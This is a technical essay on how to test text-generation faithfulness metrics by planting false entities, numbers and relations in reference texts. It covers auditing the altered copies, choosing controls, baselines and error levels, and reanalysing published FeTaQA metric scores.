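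Nan and colleagues used this method to produce 238,891 false sentences from the 7,325 examples in FeTaQA's training set, or about 33 per example. A reference with three entities, each from a column of twelve different values, would give 33 false sentences (3 × 11).

### Letting a model make the mistake

The model-based method takes the wrong name from a table-to-text system. The program gives the system the table and the question, and makes it begin with the reference's words up to the chosen entity: "... and the father and predecessor of". The system then continues the text, sampling from the likely next words instead of always taking the most likely one. If the continuation contains a different entity, the program puts that entity into the reference. For Sargon, this produced "Sargon II".

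These are mistakes that a real system might make, and they can be extrinsic. But a good system often gets the name right, which leaves no error to plant. On the same training set, this method produced 25,313 false sentences, about a tenth as many as the column swap. The smaller number matters less for testing metrics than for training, since a test needs only one false version of each reference. The larger concern is that the test will leave out references on which the system never makes a mistake, and these may not be typical.

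*Estimation of Summary-to-Text Inconsistency by Mismatched Embeddings* (Vasilyev and Bohannon, 2021) uses a simpler method that doesn't look at the source. Vasilyev and Bohannon hide a random word in a news summary, have BERT predict it, and insert BERT's top prediction that differs from the real word. The result tends to read well because BERT picks words that fit the context, but no step checks that the new word makes the summary false. If the program hid the first word of the Sargon sentence, "On the Assyrian King List" might become "In the Assyrian King List", which is harmless. Making three replacements in each summary, as they did, reduces the risk that a summary ends up with no real error. If 40% of replacements were harmless, all three would be harmless in only about 6% of summaries. The number of errors in each summary would still be unknown.

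The same uncertainty affects a newer method in *SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025), which has two models write the whole text together. One has been trained on the task and sees the source, and the other is a general language model that doesn't. Each token comes from the general model with probability $\alpha$ and from the trained one otherwise. At $\alpha = 0$ the result is ordinary system output, and at $\alpha = 1$ it has nothing to do with the source. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a 25-token sentence would get two or three tokens from the general model on average, but about 7% of such sentences would get none ($0.9^{25} \approx 0.07$). Duong and colleagues considered collecting the trained model's own unfaithful sentences instead, but decided against it because those are hard to pick out automatically. They wanted training data, where some mislabelled sentences are tolerable, but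 in a test of metrics someone would have to check each sentence.

### Rules for words and numbers

Rules are useful when the experimenter wants many errors of a particular kind. Gabriel and colleagues, for example, swapped entities and pronouns, negated verbs and replaced adjectives with their opposites. Rules can also produce the wrong relations that R2D2's swaps leave out. Replacing "son and successor" with "father and predecessor" in the Sargon sentence would reverse the family relationship without changing any names.

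For the AdvFact test sets, Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021), in *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, wrote four rules for news summaries. They then inspected 50 random results of each by hand:

| Rule | What the program does | Label correct | Grammar correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | Replaces a verb or adjective with its opposite | 90% | 84% |
| Numbers | Swaps in another number or date from the article, or adds words such as "after" or "more than" | 98% | 90% |
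| Entities | Swaps in another entity of the same type from the article | 96% | 92% |
| Pruning | Deletes a clause or a prepositional phrase | 90% | 82% |

Pruning is meant to keep the summary faithful. The number and entity rules also have harmless versions, such as shortening "Isaiah Washington" to "Isaiah".

The antonym rule finds opposites in WordNet, a dictionary database, without considering what a phrase means. It correctly replaced "commence" with "end" in a sentence about guests waiting for a show, but it also changed the White House to the "black house" in a sentence about children decorating eggs on the south lawn. The second sentence is false, so its label is right, but no summariser would write it. Chen and colleagues decided against using synonyms to create faithful copies, because a near-synonym can change the facts.

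### Edits by people

In *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) had people plant the errors. They took 100 articles and their reference summaries from the news dataset CNN/DailyMail and asked for seven false versions of each summary, one for each error type. Their instructions explained the types using a short article about the US drug regulator, the FDA, approving an Ebola vaccine in 2019. The first four examples below come from those instructions, and the other three follow the same pattern.

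| Error type | What is wrong | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic predicate | The action or event, using one from the article | "approved" becomes "produced" | 116 |
| Extrinsic predicate | The action or event, using one that isn't in the article | "approved" becomes "rejected" | 76 |
| Intrinsic entity | Who or what is involved, using a name from the article | "Ebola" becomes "COVID-19" | 128 |
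| Extrinsic entity | Who or what is involved, using an outside name | "Ebola" becomes "SARS" | 115 |
| Intrinsic circumstance | Time, duration or place, using one from the article | "2019" becomes "2014", the year of the outbreak | 82 |
| Extrinsic circumstance | Time, duration or place, using an outside one | "2019" becomes "2017" | 78 |
| Coreference | A pronoun or similar word points to the wrong thing or to nothing | "after scientists ran trials" becomes "after it ran trials" | 98 |

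To qualify, workers on a crowdsourcing site had to identify the error type in six of seven altered summaries. Ma and colleagues offered 27 places in this test, and nine people passed. The workers then had to plant the requested error while changing as little of the summary as possible. They could answer "N/A" if they thought a summary left no room for that error. They did this 18 times, and each time Ma and colleagues wrote the error themselves.

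Ma and colleagues also checked every edit by hand and found that 16% were a different type from the one they had requested. Some workers treated quantities as circumstances. One changed the value of seized drugs from $105 million to $250 million, thinking this was a circumstance error, but Ma and colleagues define it as an entity error. Others were asked to introduce a word from outside the article but used one that was in it. For an extrinsic predicate error, one wrote that floods had "pummeled" St Louis, but the article used the same verb. The researchers relabelled these edits and kept them. Even workers who had passed a test on the categories made these mistakes, so the final labels are reliable only because someone checked them all.

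For another 100 articles, different workers could plant any single error, again with a minimal edit. They had to keep the summary grammatical and plausible, and cover about as much of the article as before. Ma and colleagues added the coverage rule after some people in a pilot study just added or removed sentences or phrases. Of the 196 edits in this group, 90 were entity errors and only one was a coreference error, so an experimenter who wants a range of error types has to ask for them. Some of the edits were subtle. For example, one changed a building's "communal" elevator shaft to a "private" one, which is false only because the article mentions that several businesses use the elevator. A column swap or an antonym list would be unlikely to produce this error.

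The workers earned 50 cents per edit, or $15 an hour, so an edit took about two minutes. That is affordable for a few hundred pairs, but checking adds to the cost. Human edits also differ from typical machine errors. A summarisation model that Ma and colleagues trained usually gave the edited summaries a lower probability than its own.

### Prompting a language model

A language model can write varied errors much more cheaply than people can. Sharma and colleagues use one to plant errors in CT reports, and Gharsallah and colleagues use one in a longer procedure to falsify answers to search questions. Their program has a model paraphrase the correct answer, then parses the paraphrase to find names, quantities and other facts. It discards facts that already appear in the question, has the model rank the rest by importance, and divides the most important ones into four groups. The model then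 falsifies one group after another, producing four versions with progressively more errors.

To check the results, they had a human expert write versions of the answers to 20 questions at the same levels. Two evaluators compared the 100 pairs without knowing which text came from the model, and 85% of the pairs were ties. This is good evidence that the model did about as well as the expert, but not that either did well, since rejecting both texts also counted as a tie.

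*LLM as a Meta-Judge* relies on the prompt alone to control how severe the errors are. It asks a model to damage a reference to a given level, from 0 (a harmless paraphrase) to 5 (a severe hallucination), and records the requested level as the correct label. It does not check that a text labelled 3 is worse than one labelled 2, or that level 0 is harmless. The paper expects the damage to be less consistent in languages the model handles poorly, such as Hausa and Zulu. It also warns against using the same model to write and judge the errors, because the model may have the same blind spots in both roles.

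Current models are good at this task. As a preliminary check, *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors in scientific papers, used GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to insert errors into 20 papers. Manual inspection found that both produced valid errors for 19 of them. With only 20 papers, though, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 76% to 99%.

### Whether the new sentence is false

Column swaps depend on an assumption that Nan and colleagues state openly: the original name is the only one in the table that makes the sentence true. This works for "the father and predecessor of", because only one king succeeded Sargon. It fails for comparisons. According to the table of Assyrian kings, Sargon I reigned for 39 years, Ikunum for 7, Erishum I for 38, Puzur-Ashur II for 8 and Naram-Sin for 44. Suppose that the reference is "Sargon I reigned longer than Ikunum", and the program replaces one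 of the names:

| Name replaced | With Erishum I | With Puzur-Ashur II | With Naram-Sin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ikunum | still true | still true | false |
| Sargon I | still true | still true | still true |

Only one of the six swaps plants an error. If the other five stayed in the test set labeled "unfaithful", a metric that correctly gave them unchanged scores would appear to have failed to detect five errors.

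Nan and colleagues ran into this problem with LogicNLG, where many sentences compare things in the same column. One of its tables lists the figure skaters at the 1964 Winter Olympics, with Regine Heitzer second and Petra Burka third. When a sentence says that Heitzer outranked Burka, replacing Burka with another skater makes it false only if that skater is the winner, Sjoukje Dijkstra. Nan and colleagues suspect that this is why their training method helped less on LogicNLG than on the other two datasets.

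FeTaQA is safer because each reference answers a specific question. If the question is how Sargon's reign compared with Ikunum's, an answer about Erishum I is unfaithful even though the table supports it. Because NLI accuracy is computed without the question, the experimenter should record whether a sentence contradicts the table or only fails to answer the question.

A program can skip references that contain words such as "than", "before" or "one of", or, if the numbers are in the table, recalculate the comparison after the swap. Nan and colleagues would prefer to replace whole facts instead of names, but that requires a reliable way to extract facts in any domain. Different names for the same thing cause another problem. Chen and colleagues avoid part of it by rejecting a replacement if either name contains the other, so "Washington" can't replace "Isaiah Washington". This doesn't catch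 nicknames or alternative spellings, such as the table's "Puzur-Aššur" for "Puzur-Ashur".

### Whether the reference was faithful

A false copy is useful only if the original is a fair example of a faithful text, which it isn't in many datasets. Dhingra and colleagues had three workers judge each reference and took the majority vote to get their figure of 62% for WikiBio references with extra information. The workers agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa was 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), partly because they had different ideas of what a reader can infer from a table. The exact figure is uncertain, but the problem is clearly large. When workers compared texts in pairs, they also preferred the best system's output to the references.

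Such references are common in datasets built by matching existing texts with data. *Generating Faithful Text From a Knowledge Graph with Noisy Reference Text* (Hashem, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of Melbourne house sales whose references are the original advertisements, which praise features missing from the structured data. It reports a similar problem in GenWiki, which pairs Wikipedia text with facts from a database. Ma and colleagues avoided XSum, a set of BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries, because its references are so often unfaithful.

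Ma and colleagues accept that some CNN/DailyMail references may themselves be unfaithful, but argue that the altered copy is always worse, so comparing the two remains valid. That is true only if the edit changes something the source supports. Replacing "Silkworm" with "Grateful Dead" in the reference about Michael Dahlquist exchanges one band that isn't in the table for another, so neither version is less faithful. The argument also doesn't help with tests that compare faithful and unfaithful texts across different sources, because those tests would wrongly label an unfaithful original as faithful.

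### Whether only one thing changed

If the altered copy is clumsy as well as false, a metric may lower its score for the clumsiness. Chen and colleagues inspected their altered texts and found faulty grammar in 8% to 18% of those made by each rule. Language models make these mistakes too. Gharsallah and colleagues give an example about Independence Day in which the model changes "On this day" to "On that moment", which is bad English but adds no new fact.

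Less obviously, the altered text in the same example contradicts itself. At the lowest level of damage, the model changes the date of the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, 1776. But the text still calls the holiday the Fourth of July and places the vote for independence "two days earlier, on July 2". A judge could therefore spot the error without the correct answer. Other changes can cause similar contradictions. Replacing a man's name with a woman's but leaving "he" in the next clause adds a second error, and a new year of death may fall before the year of birth.

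### Checking a sample by hand

An audit before the test can catch most of these problems. It needs two readers who did not write the errors.

1. Draw a random sample for each method and error type. If 45 of 50 items are valid, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. With 190 valid items out of 200, the range narrows to between 91% and 97%.
2. Give the readers each source with either the original or the altered text, in random order and without labels. For every text, they decide whether the source supports it and, for a dataset like FeTaQA, whether it answers the question.
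3. Have them read the altered texts again without the source, and mark bad grammar, absurdities and contradictions.
4. Show them each pair side by side with the differences highlighted. They count the changes and name the error type. To tell intrinsic from extrinsic errors, they search the source for the new word instead of trusting their memory.
5. Let a third reader settle disagreements, and report how often the first two agreed.
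6. Remove pairs with an unfaithful original or a copy that is still faithful, and correct wrong error types. If one method or type fails often, fix the procedure, generate the texts again and audit a new sample, because the texts that nobody read will have the same faults.

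## Choosing the error level, the comparison text and the controls

Once the false copies have passed an audit, the experimenter must choose how many errors to plant, which text to compare the copies with, and which other edits to score as controls. Any of these choices can determine whether a metric passes the test.

### Altering more texts

The contamination level is the share of sentences that contain a planted error, so it can vary even when the total number of errors is fixed. If 900 sentences contain 900 errors, the level is 100% when every sentence has one error but 33% when every third sentence has three. A metric's average score can be quite different for these two sets.

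R2D2 varies the contamination level and keeps to one wrong entity per text. For most metrics, the result at the middle levels follows from the two ends. Let $s_i$ be the score of text $i$ and $s_i'$ the score of its false copy, and let $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{s}'$ be their averages over the test set. If the experimenter replaces a randomly chosen share $p$ of the texts, each text contributes $s_i$ with probability $1-p$ and $s_i'$ with probability $p$. The expected average is therefore

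$$E[S(p)] = (1-p)\,\bar{s} + p\,\bar{s}'.$$

A metric's average score should change linearly with the share of altered texts, whatever the metric measures. If it averages 100 on the clean set and 90 on the fully altered one, it should score about 97.5, 95 and 92.5 when 25%, 50% and 75% of the texts are altered. The scores that Nan and colleagues published lie close to such lines.

A steady decline in a metric's score across five contamination levels is not evidence that the metric tracks faithfulness, because a simple letter count can show the same decline. If the false names happen to be slightly shorter than the true ones, average sentence length falls in a straight line as contamination rises, and its correlation with the contamination level is close to −1.

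The information is in $\bar{s}$, $\bar{s}'$ and the spread of the individual changes. Suppose one metric takes 10 points off every false copy, while another takes 100 points off one copy in ten and nothing off the rest. Both produce the same line, but the second metric clearly identifies a tenth of the errors, while the first may be unable to identify any because 10 points is less than the normal difference between two faithful texts.

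The spread also determines how far a middle level should stray from the line. If $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the changes $s_i' - s_i$ and the test has $N$ texts, random selection moves the average by about

$$\sigma_d\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

For a pass-or-fail metric that rejects half of the false copies and leaves the other scores unchanged, $\sigma_d$ is 50 points. With FeTaQA's 2,003 texts and $p = 0.5$, the formula gives about 0.6 points. If a middle level is three points off the line, the program probably has a bug or the selection wasn't random. The middle levels are therefore useful for checking the code, but an experimenter who trusts the code can skip them.

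BLEU comes very close to the line but doesn't follow it exactly, because it pools its counts. In a test set containing only copies of the king sentence, half of them with the wrong name, BLEU would be 94.10, and the straight line gives 94.09. The formula can fail badly for metrics such as MAUVE, which compares one whole collection of texts with another and doesn't score individual texts.

### Putting more errors in each text

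No such formula applies to errors per text, because a second error changes a sentence that is already wrong. If a classifier rejects the king sentence because of "Erishum I", another wrong name can't lower the sentence's score, but a count of matching words would fall again. A curve over errors per text can be straight, level off or rise, as ROUGE-1 did in one of the news tests by Gabriel and colleagues, so its shape does provide information about the metric.

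Gharsallah and colleagues plotted such curves for their answers to search questions. One of their metrics, from the evaluation toolkit RAGAS, has a language model split an answer into claims and check each against the correct answer. Its score fell steadily from 1 to about 0.2 over the four levels of damage, as it should if about 20% of the facts survive at the last level. The curve for Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically for grading, was much flatter, because it often scored correct answers too low and scored false ones too high.

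A single number for the whole curve can hide its shape. Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *WORKFLOWPERTURB*, deleted steps from 4,973 workflows, which are step-by-step plans for tasks such as finding a kettle and putting it away. Their severity scale is the share of steps deleted from each plan:

| Metric | 10% deleted | 30% deleted | 50% deleted | Drop, 10% to 30% | Drop, 30% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
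| Graph F1 (matches steps and their links) | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| LLM judge | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| BERTScore | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.13 | −0.04 |

Averaging the slopes of the two intervals would be misleading, because the middle score cancels out:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{s_{10}-s_{30}}{0.2}+\frac{s_{30}-s_{50}}{0.2}\right] = 2.5\,(s_{10}-s_{50}).$$

BERTScore's average slope of 0.24 looks like a gentle decline, but the score fell and then rose. Kanda and colleagues therefore also report the slope of each interval, which is easy to do in any test with three or more levels.

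BERTScore rose with heavier deletion because the program compared only as many steps as the shorter plan had, starting from the top. This left only the first few steps, which deletion had moved the least. Under the judge's instructions, a plan that "omits several key steps" scores 2 out of 5, which may be why further deletions lowered the score so little. The percentages are also rough because half of the plans have six steps or fewer, and deleting "10%" of a six-step plan means deleting one step, or 17%. Reporting the actual number of errors avoids this problem.

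Each error level should use the same texts. Only sentences with at least three entities can hold three wrong names, and these sentences tend to be longer. Comparing them with one-error versions of all sentences would mix the effect of length with the effect of the number of errors. Keeping the earlier errors when adding a new one also helps, because each level then differs from the previous one by a single error.

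### Comparing a reference with itself

Nan and colleagues compare each false copy with the reference it came from. The unaltered reference is therefore compared with itself, so BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore start at 100 and TER at 0, and no edit can improve these scores. A string metric will pass this test whether the edit changes a fact or only the wording, and how much the score worsens depends mostly on how many words changed and where.

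He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, avoid this by using two references that different people wrote for the same input. They score reference A against reference B to get a base score, then alter A and score it against B again. A metric fails if the altered set does not score below the base. A lower score is no longer automatic, and some variants of BERTScore failed when the team cut off the ends of summaries.

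The king sentence shows how much the choice can matter. Take the FeTaQA reference as A and the earlier free rewording ("... Sargon succeeded his father Ikunum, and his son Puzur-Ashur II succeeded him") as B. BLEU gives these scores:

| Version of A | Against A itself | Against B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 27.3 |
| "was both" instead of "appears as" (harmless) | 84.7 | 27.3 |
| "Erishum I" instead of "Puzur-Ashur II" (false) | 88.2 | 25.4 |

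Against B, the harmless edit no longer lowers the score, since B contains neither "appears as" nor "was both", but the false name does, because it removes words that both writers used. Two people describing the same fact tend to share names more than phrasing, so a second reference gives more weight to the words that matter. This won't always happen, since another writer might have used "appears as" or spelled the king's name "Puzur-Aššur".

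*DEMETR*, a test for translation metrics by Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022), suggests how often a metric fails without self-comparison. They took about 1,000 machine translations, corrected the worst mistakes by hand, planted one error at a time, and scored each version against a human translation. BLEU scored the version without the planted error higher in only 78.7% of pairs, and BERTScore did so in 98.1%. Ties counted as failures, and BLEU can give a tie when the altered word already had no match in the human translation.

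A second reference has drawbacks. Two people summarizing the same article often choose different facts, and if B leaves out the fact that was changed in A, a string metric has nothing to compare that fact with. He and colleagues used the dataset's own news summaries as A and ten other human summaries of each article as B, and ROUGE-L was only 28.6 out of 100 even before errors were planted. FeTaQA should be easier because the question determines most of the content, but it has only one answer per question, so someone would have to write the others. For one of their translation sets, He and colleagues had two graduate students write second translations of 100 paragraphs and correct each other's work.

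The other option is to compare the text with its source. Metrics such as NLI accuracy do this by design, and clean references may not get a perfect score. On FeTaQA, their NLI accuracy was about 86%. String metrics give a very narrow range of scores, because a one-sentence summary covers little of an article. In the test by Gabriel and colleagues, the original summaries of BBC stories had a ROUGE-1 of only 10.6. Comparison with the source also raises the scores of intrinsic errors, since a wrong name taken from the source matches it as well as the right name does.

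### A harmless edit of the same size

Whatever the comparison text, the test needs a control for the effect of rewording: a version of each text with the same meaning and the same number of changed words. If $\bar{s}^{\,h}$ is the average score of these harmless versions, the extra cost of the error is

$$(\bar{s}-\bar{s}') - (\bar{s}-\bar{s}^{\,h}) = \bar{s}^{\,h}-\bar{s}'.$$

The original cancels out, so the main comparison is between the harmless version and the false one. In the table above, BLEU's result is −3.5 against A and +1.9 against B.

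Research on prompts shows how a missing control can mislead. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found that changing a patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed the language model DeepSeek-R1's answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, so the first figure alone isn't evidence of sensitivity to gender. For a fair comparison, they have a language model produce a paraphrase that changes the same share of words as the edit of interest, to within half a percentage point. If it can't in 50 attempts, they take the closest version that changes fewer words.

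In a test of metrics, it is safer for the control to change more words than the planted error does. If it changes fewer, the error seems to affect the score more than it really does. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares each kind of damage with the most heavily reworded version of the same passages. It reports each score as the number of standard deviations from what two sets of human texts would normally produce. Adding contradictions to the passages moved the usual version of MAUVE by 27.6 standard deviations, only slightly more than the 27.3 from harmless paraphrasing.

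Metrics built to check facts also need the control. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested metrics on unfaithful summaries that people had corrected with minimal edits, and on summaries that GPT-4 had reworded without changing the facts. The scores of some metrics, including one based on NLI, changed more after the rewording than after the corrections. This test removes errors instead of planting them, and has the advantage that the errors came from real systems.

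Since position affects BLEU, the control should also be in about the same part of the sentence as the error. In the king sentence, replacing "father and predecessor" with "parent and forerunner" would change two words just before the name. A reader or a language model then has to confirm that the meaning hasn't changed. *perturber* (2026), a service that generates harmless rewordings, combines an LLM judge's verdict on meaning with edit distance, a count of the characters or words that changed. Edit distance is needed because a judge will find that two nearly identical texts mean the same thing.

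A much stricter control is a free paraphrase that shares few words with the original. *MENLI* (2022) compares such a paraphrase with a near-copy that contains an error, and a good metric should score the paraphrase higher. On a comparable test in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors* (2021), metrics built on BERT and similar models did badly, and on one of the datasets they clearly favoured near-copies with a different meaning. A metric can therefore pass the matched control and fail this one. The matched control isolates the effect of the error, while the free paraphrase is closer to how people use metrics, since real systems seldom repeat the reference word for word.

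### Where the scale ends

A half-point drop is hard to interpret without knowing how low the score could go. Scoring an unrelated text gives a practical lower bound. Gabriel and colleagues used a random summary from the same collection. For the BBC stories, BERTScore was 83.8 for the right summary and 80.1 for the random one, so half a point is about a seventh of the usable range.

Karpinska and colleagues turn this into a ratio. For each translation, they divide the drop caused by an error by the drop caused by handing in an empty text:

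$$z = \frac{\text{score of original} - \text{score of altered version}}{\text{score of original} - \text{score of empty text}}$$

BERTScore's average ratio was 0.044 for a wrong number and 0.33 for lowercasing the sentence. However, an empty text is an extreme floor. An unrelated sentence of normal length is closer to a failure that a system might produce, and for FeTaQA it could be the answer to another randomly chosen question. Dividing the average drop by the average distance to the floor is also safer than averaging the ratios, because a few texts that already score near the floor can produce very large ratios.

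Unrelated text can serve as the floor only if the metric reliably scores it below the correct text. COMET-QE, a translation metric that uses no reference, scored the correct translation above an unrelated one only about half the time, so a ratio based on unrelated text would be meaningless for it.

### Random draws and sampling error

The program chooses at random which name to replace and what to replace it with. Gabriel and colleagues average their results over five runs, and He and colleagues give the standard deviation over five. At 100% contamination every text is altered, so the selection of texts can't vary, but a new run can still replace Erishum's name with Ikunum's or change a different entity. If the result varies widely between runs, a few unusually easy or hard replacements may be responsible.

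The number of texts limits precision too. NLI accuracy for the unaltered FeTaQA references was 86.17%. If the 2,003 texts are a random sample of similar texts, the standard error of this rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8617\times 0.1383}{2003}} \approx 0.0077,$$

or about 0.8 points. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 84.7% to 87.7%. With 500 texts the standard error would be 1.5 points. These figures don't include the classifier's own mistakes, which more texts would not remove.

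Comparing versions of the same texts is more precise than comparing separate samples, because most of the difference between easy and hard texts cancels out. If a harmless rewording makes 60 of the 2,003 texts go from pass to fail and 40 go from fail to pass, the pass rate falls by 1 percentage point. The standard error of this difference is 0.5 points when the analysis pairs the two versions of each text, compared with 1.1 points when it treats them as separate samples.

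For scores such as BLEU, which have no simple formula for a confidence interval, the experimenter can use a paired bootstrap. The program draws 2,003 sources at random with replacement, keeps all versions of each source together, recalculates the difference, and repeats this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. The program should draw sources rather than individual sentences because 33 false versions of one reference are far from independent tests.

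### A recommended design

For a dataset like FeTaQA, a good test would start with at least 500 audited references that contain three or more replaceable entities, and make these versions of each:

| Version | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Original | Gives the clean score |
| One wrong entity | Gives the main result |
| Two and then three wrong entities, keeping the earlier ones | Shows whether the score keeps falling |
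| Harmless edit with at least as many changed words, in about the same place | Measures the cost of changing the wording |
| Free paraphrase | Shows whether a faithful text can score below a false one |
| Answer to another question | Gives the floor |

Someone who has seen the table and the question, but not the original answer, should write a second reference for each item. String metrics, BERTScore and PARENT then use it in place of the original. If there is no money for second references, the original can serve as the comparison text, but only the difference in score between the harmless edit and the false copy is worth interpreting.

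The experimenter repeats the choice of wrong entities five times and reports the average scores of the clean and fully altered texts, the drop for each added error, and the drop as a share of the distance to the floor. A histogram of the score changes for individual texts shows whether a few large drops account for the average. The main result is $\bar{s}^{\,h}-\bar{s}'$ with its confidence interval, and a metric where higher is better passes only if the whole interval is above zero.

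## The 2022 experiment on table descriptions

Nan and colleagues used the 2,003 references in FeTaQA's test set. They made five versions of the set, in which 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the sentences contain a wrong entity, and scored each version against the original references. The table gives three of the five levels. Its "midpoint" column is the average of the scores at 0 and 100%, which is the score the straight-line formula gives for 50%.

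| Score | 0% | 50% | Midpoint | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI-Acc | 86.17 | 61.21 | 61.19 | 36.20 |
| sacreBLEU | 100 | 92.2 | 92.2 | 84.4 |
| ROUGE-1 | 100 | 95.28 | 95.24 | 90.47 |
| ROUGE-2 | 100 | 92.63 | 92.57 | 85.13 |
| ROUGE-L | 100 | 95.29 | 95.24 | 90.48 |
| PARENT | 89.87 | 84.63 | 84.52 | 79.16 |
| METEOR | 99.99 | 96.24 | 96.24 | 92.48 |
| TER (lower is better) | 0 | 5.18 | 5.18 | 10.36 |
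| BERTScore | 100 | 98.87 | 98.86 | 97.72 |
| Reference coverage (RC) | 99.95 | 93.01 | 92.83 | 85.70 |
| Entities in reference and table (RI) | 94.15 | 87.53 | 87.54 | 80.93 |
| Entities in reference only (RM) | 5.80 | 5.55 | 5.52 | 5.24 |
| Entities in table only (MI) | 0 | 5.86 | 5.86 | 11.72 |
| Entities in neither (MM) | 0.05 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 2.11 |

All 14 scores at the 50% level are within 0.2 points of the midpoint. The largest departure from the line is for NLI-Acc at 25%, which scores 73.29 instead of 73.68. Choosing sentences at random would typically move that score by about half a point, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

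Nan and colleagues conclude that most of the metrics can reflect the degree of unfaithfulness. Comparing the reference with itself guaranteed this result for the metrics that use only the reference. How far the scores dropped is more interesting than the fact that they dropped.

### Two changed words per sentence

FeTaQA's answers average 18.9 tokens, so a TER of 10.36% means that it takes about two edits to turn a false sentence back into its reference. Two edits also predict the other string scores quite well. If a two-word name changes in a 19-token sentence, 17 tokens still match and ROUGE-1 is 89.5, compared with 90.47 in the test. BLEU would be 79.1 with the name in the middle of the sentence and 84.0 with the name just before the full stop. The test used a procedure that favours names late in the sentence, and its BLEU score was 84.4.

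The test had no harmless edits to compare with, so the string scores show only how much text changed.

PARENT's drop of 10.7 points is harder to interpret because Nan and colleagues don't report how they set $\lambda$ or whether they gave the metric the whole table. A typical FeTaQA answer uses only about a tenth of the table's cells. The high clean score of 89.87 therefore suggests that covering the whole table had little weight in the score, or that PARENT received only the relevant cells.

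The drops look small beside the scores of real systems. R2D2's main experiments used T5, a pretrained language model, which Nan and colleagues trained on FeTaQA both in the ordinary way and with their own method:

| Score | References, all falsified | T5, ordinary training | T5, R2D2 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| sacreBLEU | 84.4 | 30.5 | 31.5 |
| PARENT | 79.16 | 44.24 | 45.32 |
| METEOR | 92.48 | 55.2 | 56.27 |
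| TER (lower is better) | 10.36 | 66.37 | 68.55 |
| Reference coverage | 85.70 | 72.30 | 73.06 |
| NLI-Acc | 36.20 | 74.79 | 77.93 |

The falsified references score worse than the systems only on NLI-Acc. The comparison is uneven, since no real system writes near-copies of the reference, but it shows how much each kind of difference affects the scores. A wrong name in every sentence lowers BLEU by 15.6 points, while the ordinary differences in wording and content between a system's output and the reference lower it by almost 70. Variation that large could easily hide an improvement in faithfulness. R2D2 training raised NLI-Acc by 3.1 points and BLEU by 1.0, but it made TER worse by 2.2.

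In a more recent experiment on ToTTo, similarity to the reference and support from the table diverged more sharply. Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, tested LLaDA, a language model that fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised its BLEU from 11.3 to 22.0 but lowered its entailment score against the table from 0.78 to 0.52. A fine-tuned version had the highest BLEU in the study, 24.15, but an entailment score of only 0.355.

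It is less clear that the text with higher BLEU was really less faithful. LLaDA's output without examples may have scored well on entailment because it stayed close to the table's wording. Merimi and colleagues labelled outputs by hand only for prompts with three examples. In that sample of 30 outputs per model, 14 of LLaDA's (47%) and 8 of the fine-tuned version's (27%) were faithful, a difference that could be due to chance.

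### A BERTScore of nearly 98

BERTScore is still 97.72 when every sentence in the set has a wrong entity, which Nan and colleagues single out as a warning. In their earlier FeTaQA paper, they reported BERTScores from 0.88 to 0.96 (88 to 96 on this scale) for five systems, so the set of false answers scores higher than all five.

Averaging over tokens explains the score of 97.72. If about two of 18.9 tokens change and the rest keep a similarity of 1, the wrong tokens' best matches have a similarity of about 0.78.

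Part of the effect comes from the scale, though. The R2D2 paper doesn't say whether its BERTScores are raw or rescaled. They are probably raw, because the FeTaQA paper reports 0.88 for a system with a BLEU of only 9, which would be implausibly high for a rescaled score. With a baseline of 0.83, as in the translation example from BERTScore's developers, rescaling would put the final score at about 87 and turn the drop of 2.3 points into one of about 13, which is larger than ROUGE-1's. The table therefore doesn't show that BERTScore is a quarter as sensitive to a wrong name as ROUGE-1.

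On either scale, right and wrong answers can be hard to tell apart when the comparison text isn't the original sentence. Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, had a language model answer 350 questions from a single table row. For half the questions, they first replaced the correct value in the row with another from the same column. They then compared each answer with the correct value alone. The scores of right and wrong answers overlapped so much that neither BERTScore nor sacreBLEU could usefully separate them. In an example from another dataset, an answer that gives the correct population of Dawson City, 1,375, has a BERTScore of 0.83, and one that gives 45,000 has 0.81. In a second example, about the age of a football team, the wrong answer scores slightly higher. Comparing a full sentence with a bare number is a harsh test of both metrics,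 but it removes the advantage that R2D2's design gave them.

### Which entities went wrong

The planting program finds the entities in the reference and replaces one of them, and the entity-scoring program counts how many of the reference's entities remain, so reference coverage has to fall. The test left out errors that a recogniser can't mark, such as a wrong verb or a reversed family relationship, and these are exactly the errors that entity scores miss. The paper doesn't specify whether the same recogniser did both jobs. If it did, any name it overlooked when scoring could not have been replaced either. The good results for these scores are therefore partly due to the test's design. Errors written by people would be a fairer test.

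Even so, the drop in coverage is smaller than expected. If each sentence loses one entity, a drop of 14 points implies about seven entities per sentence, which is a lot for 19 words. With three or four entities, the drop should be 25 to 33 points. The scoring program may have counted loose matches or items that the planting program didn't treat as candidates. The paper gives no breakdown to settle this.

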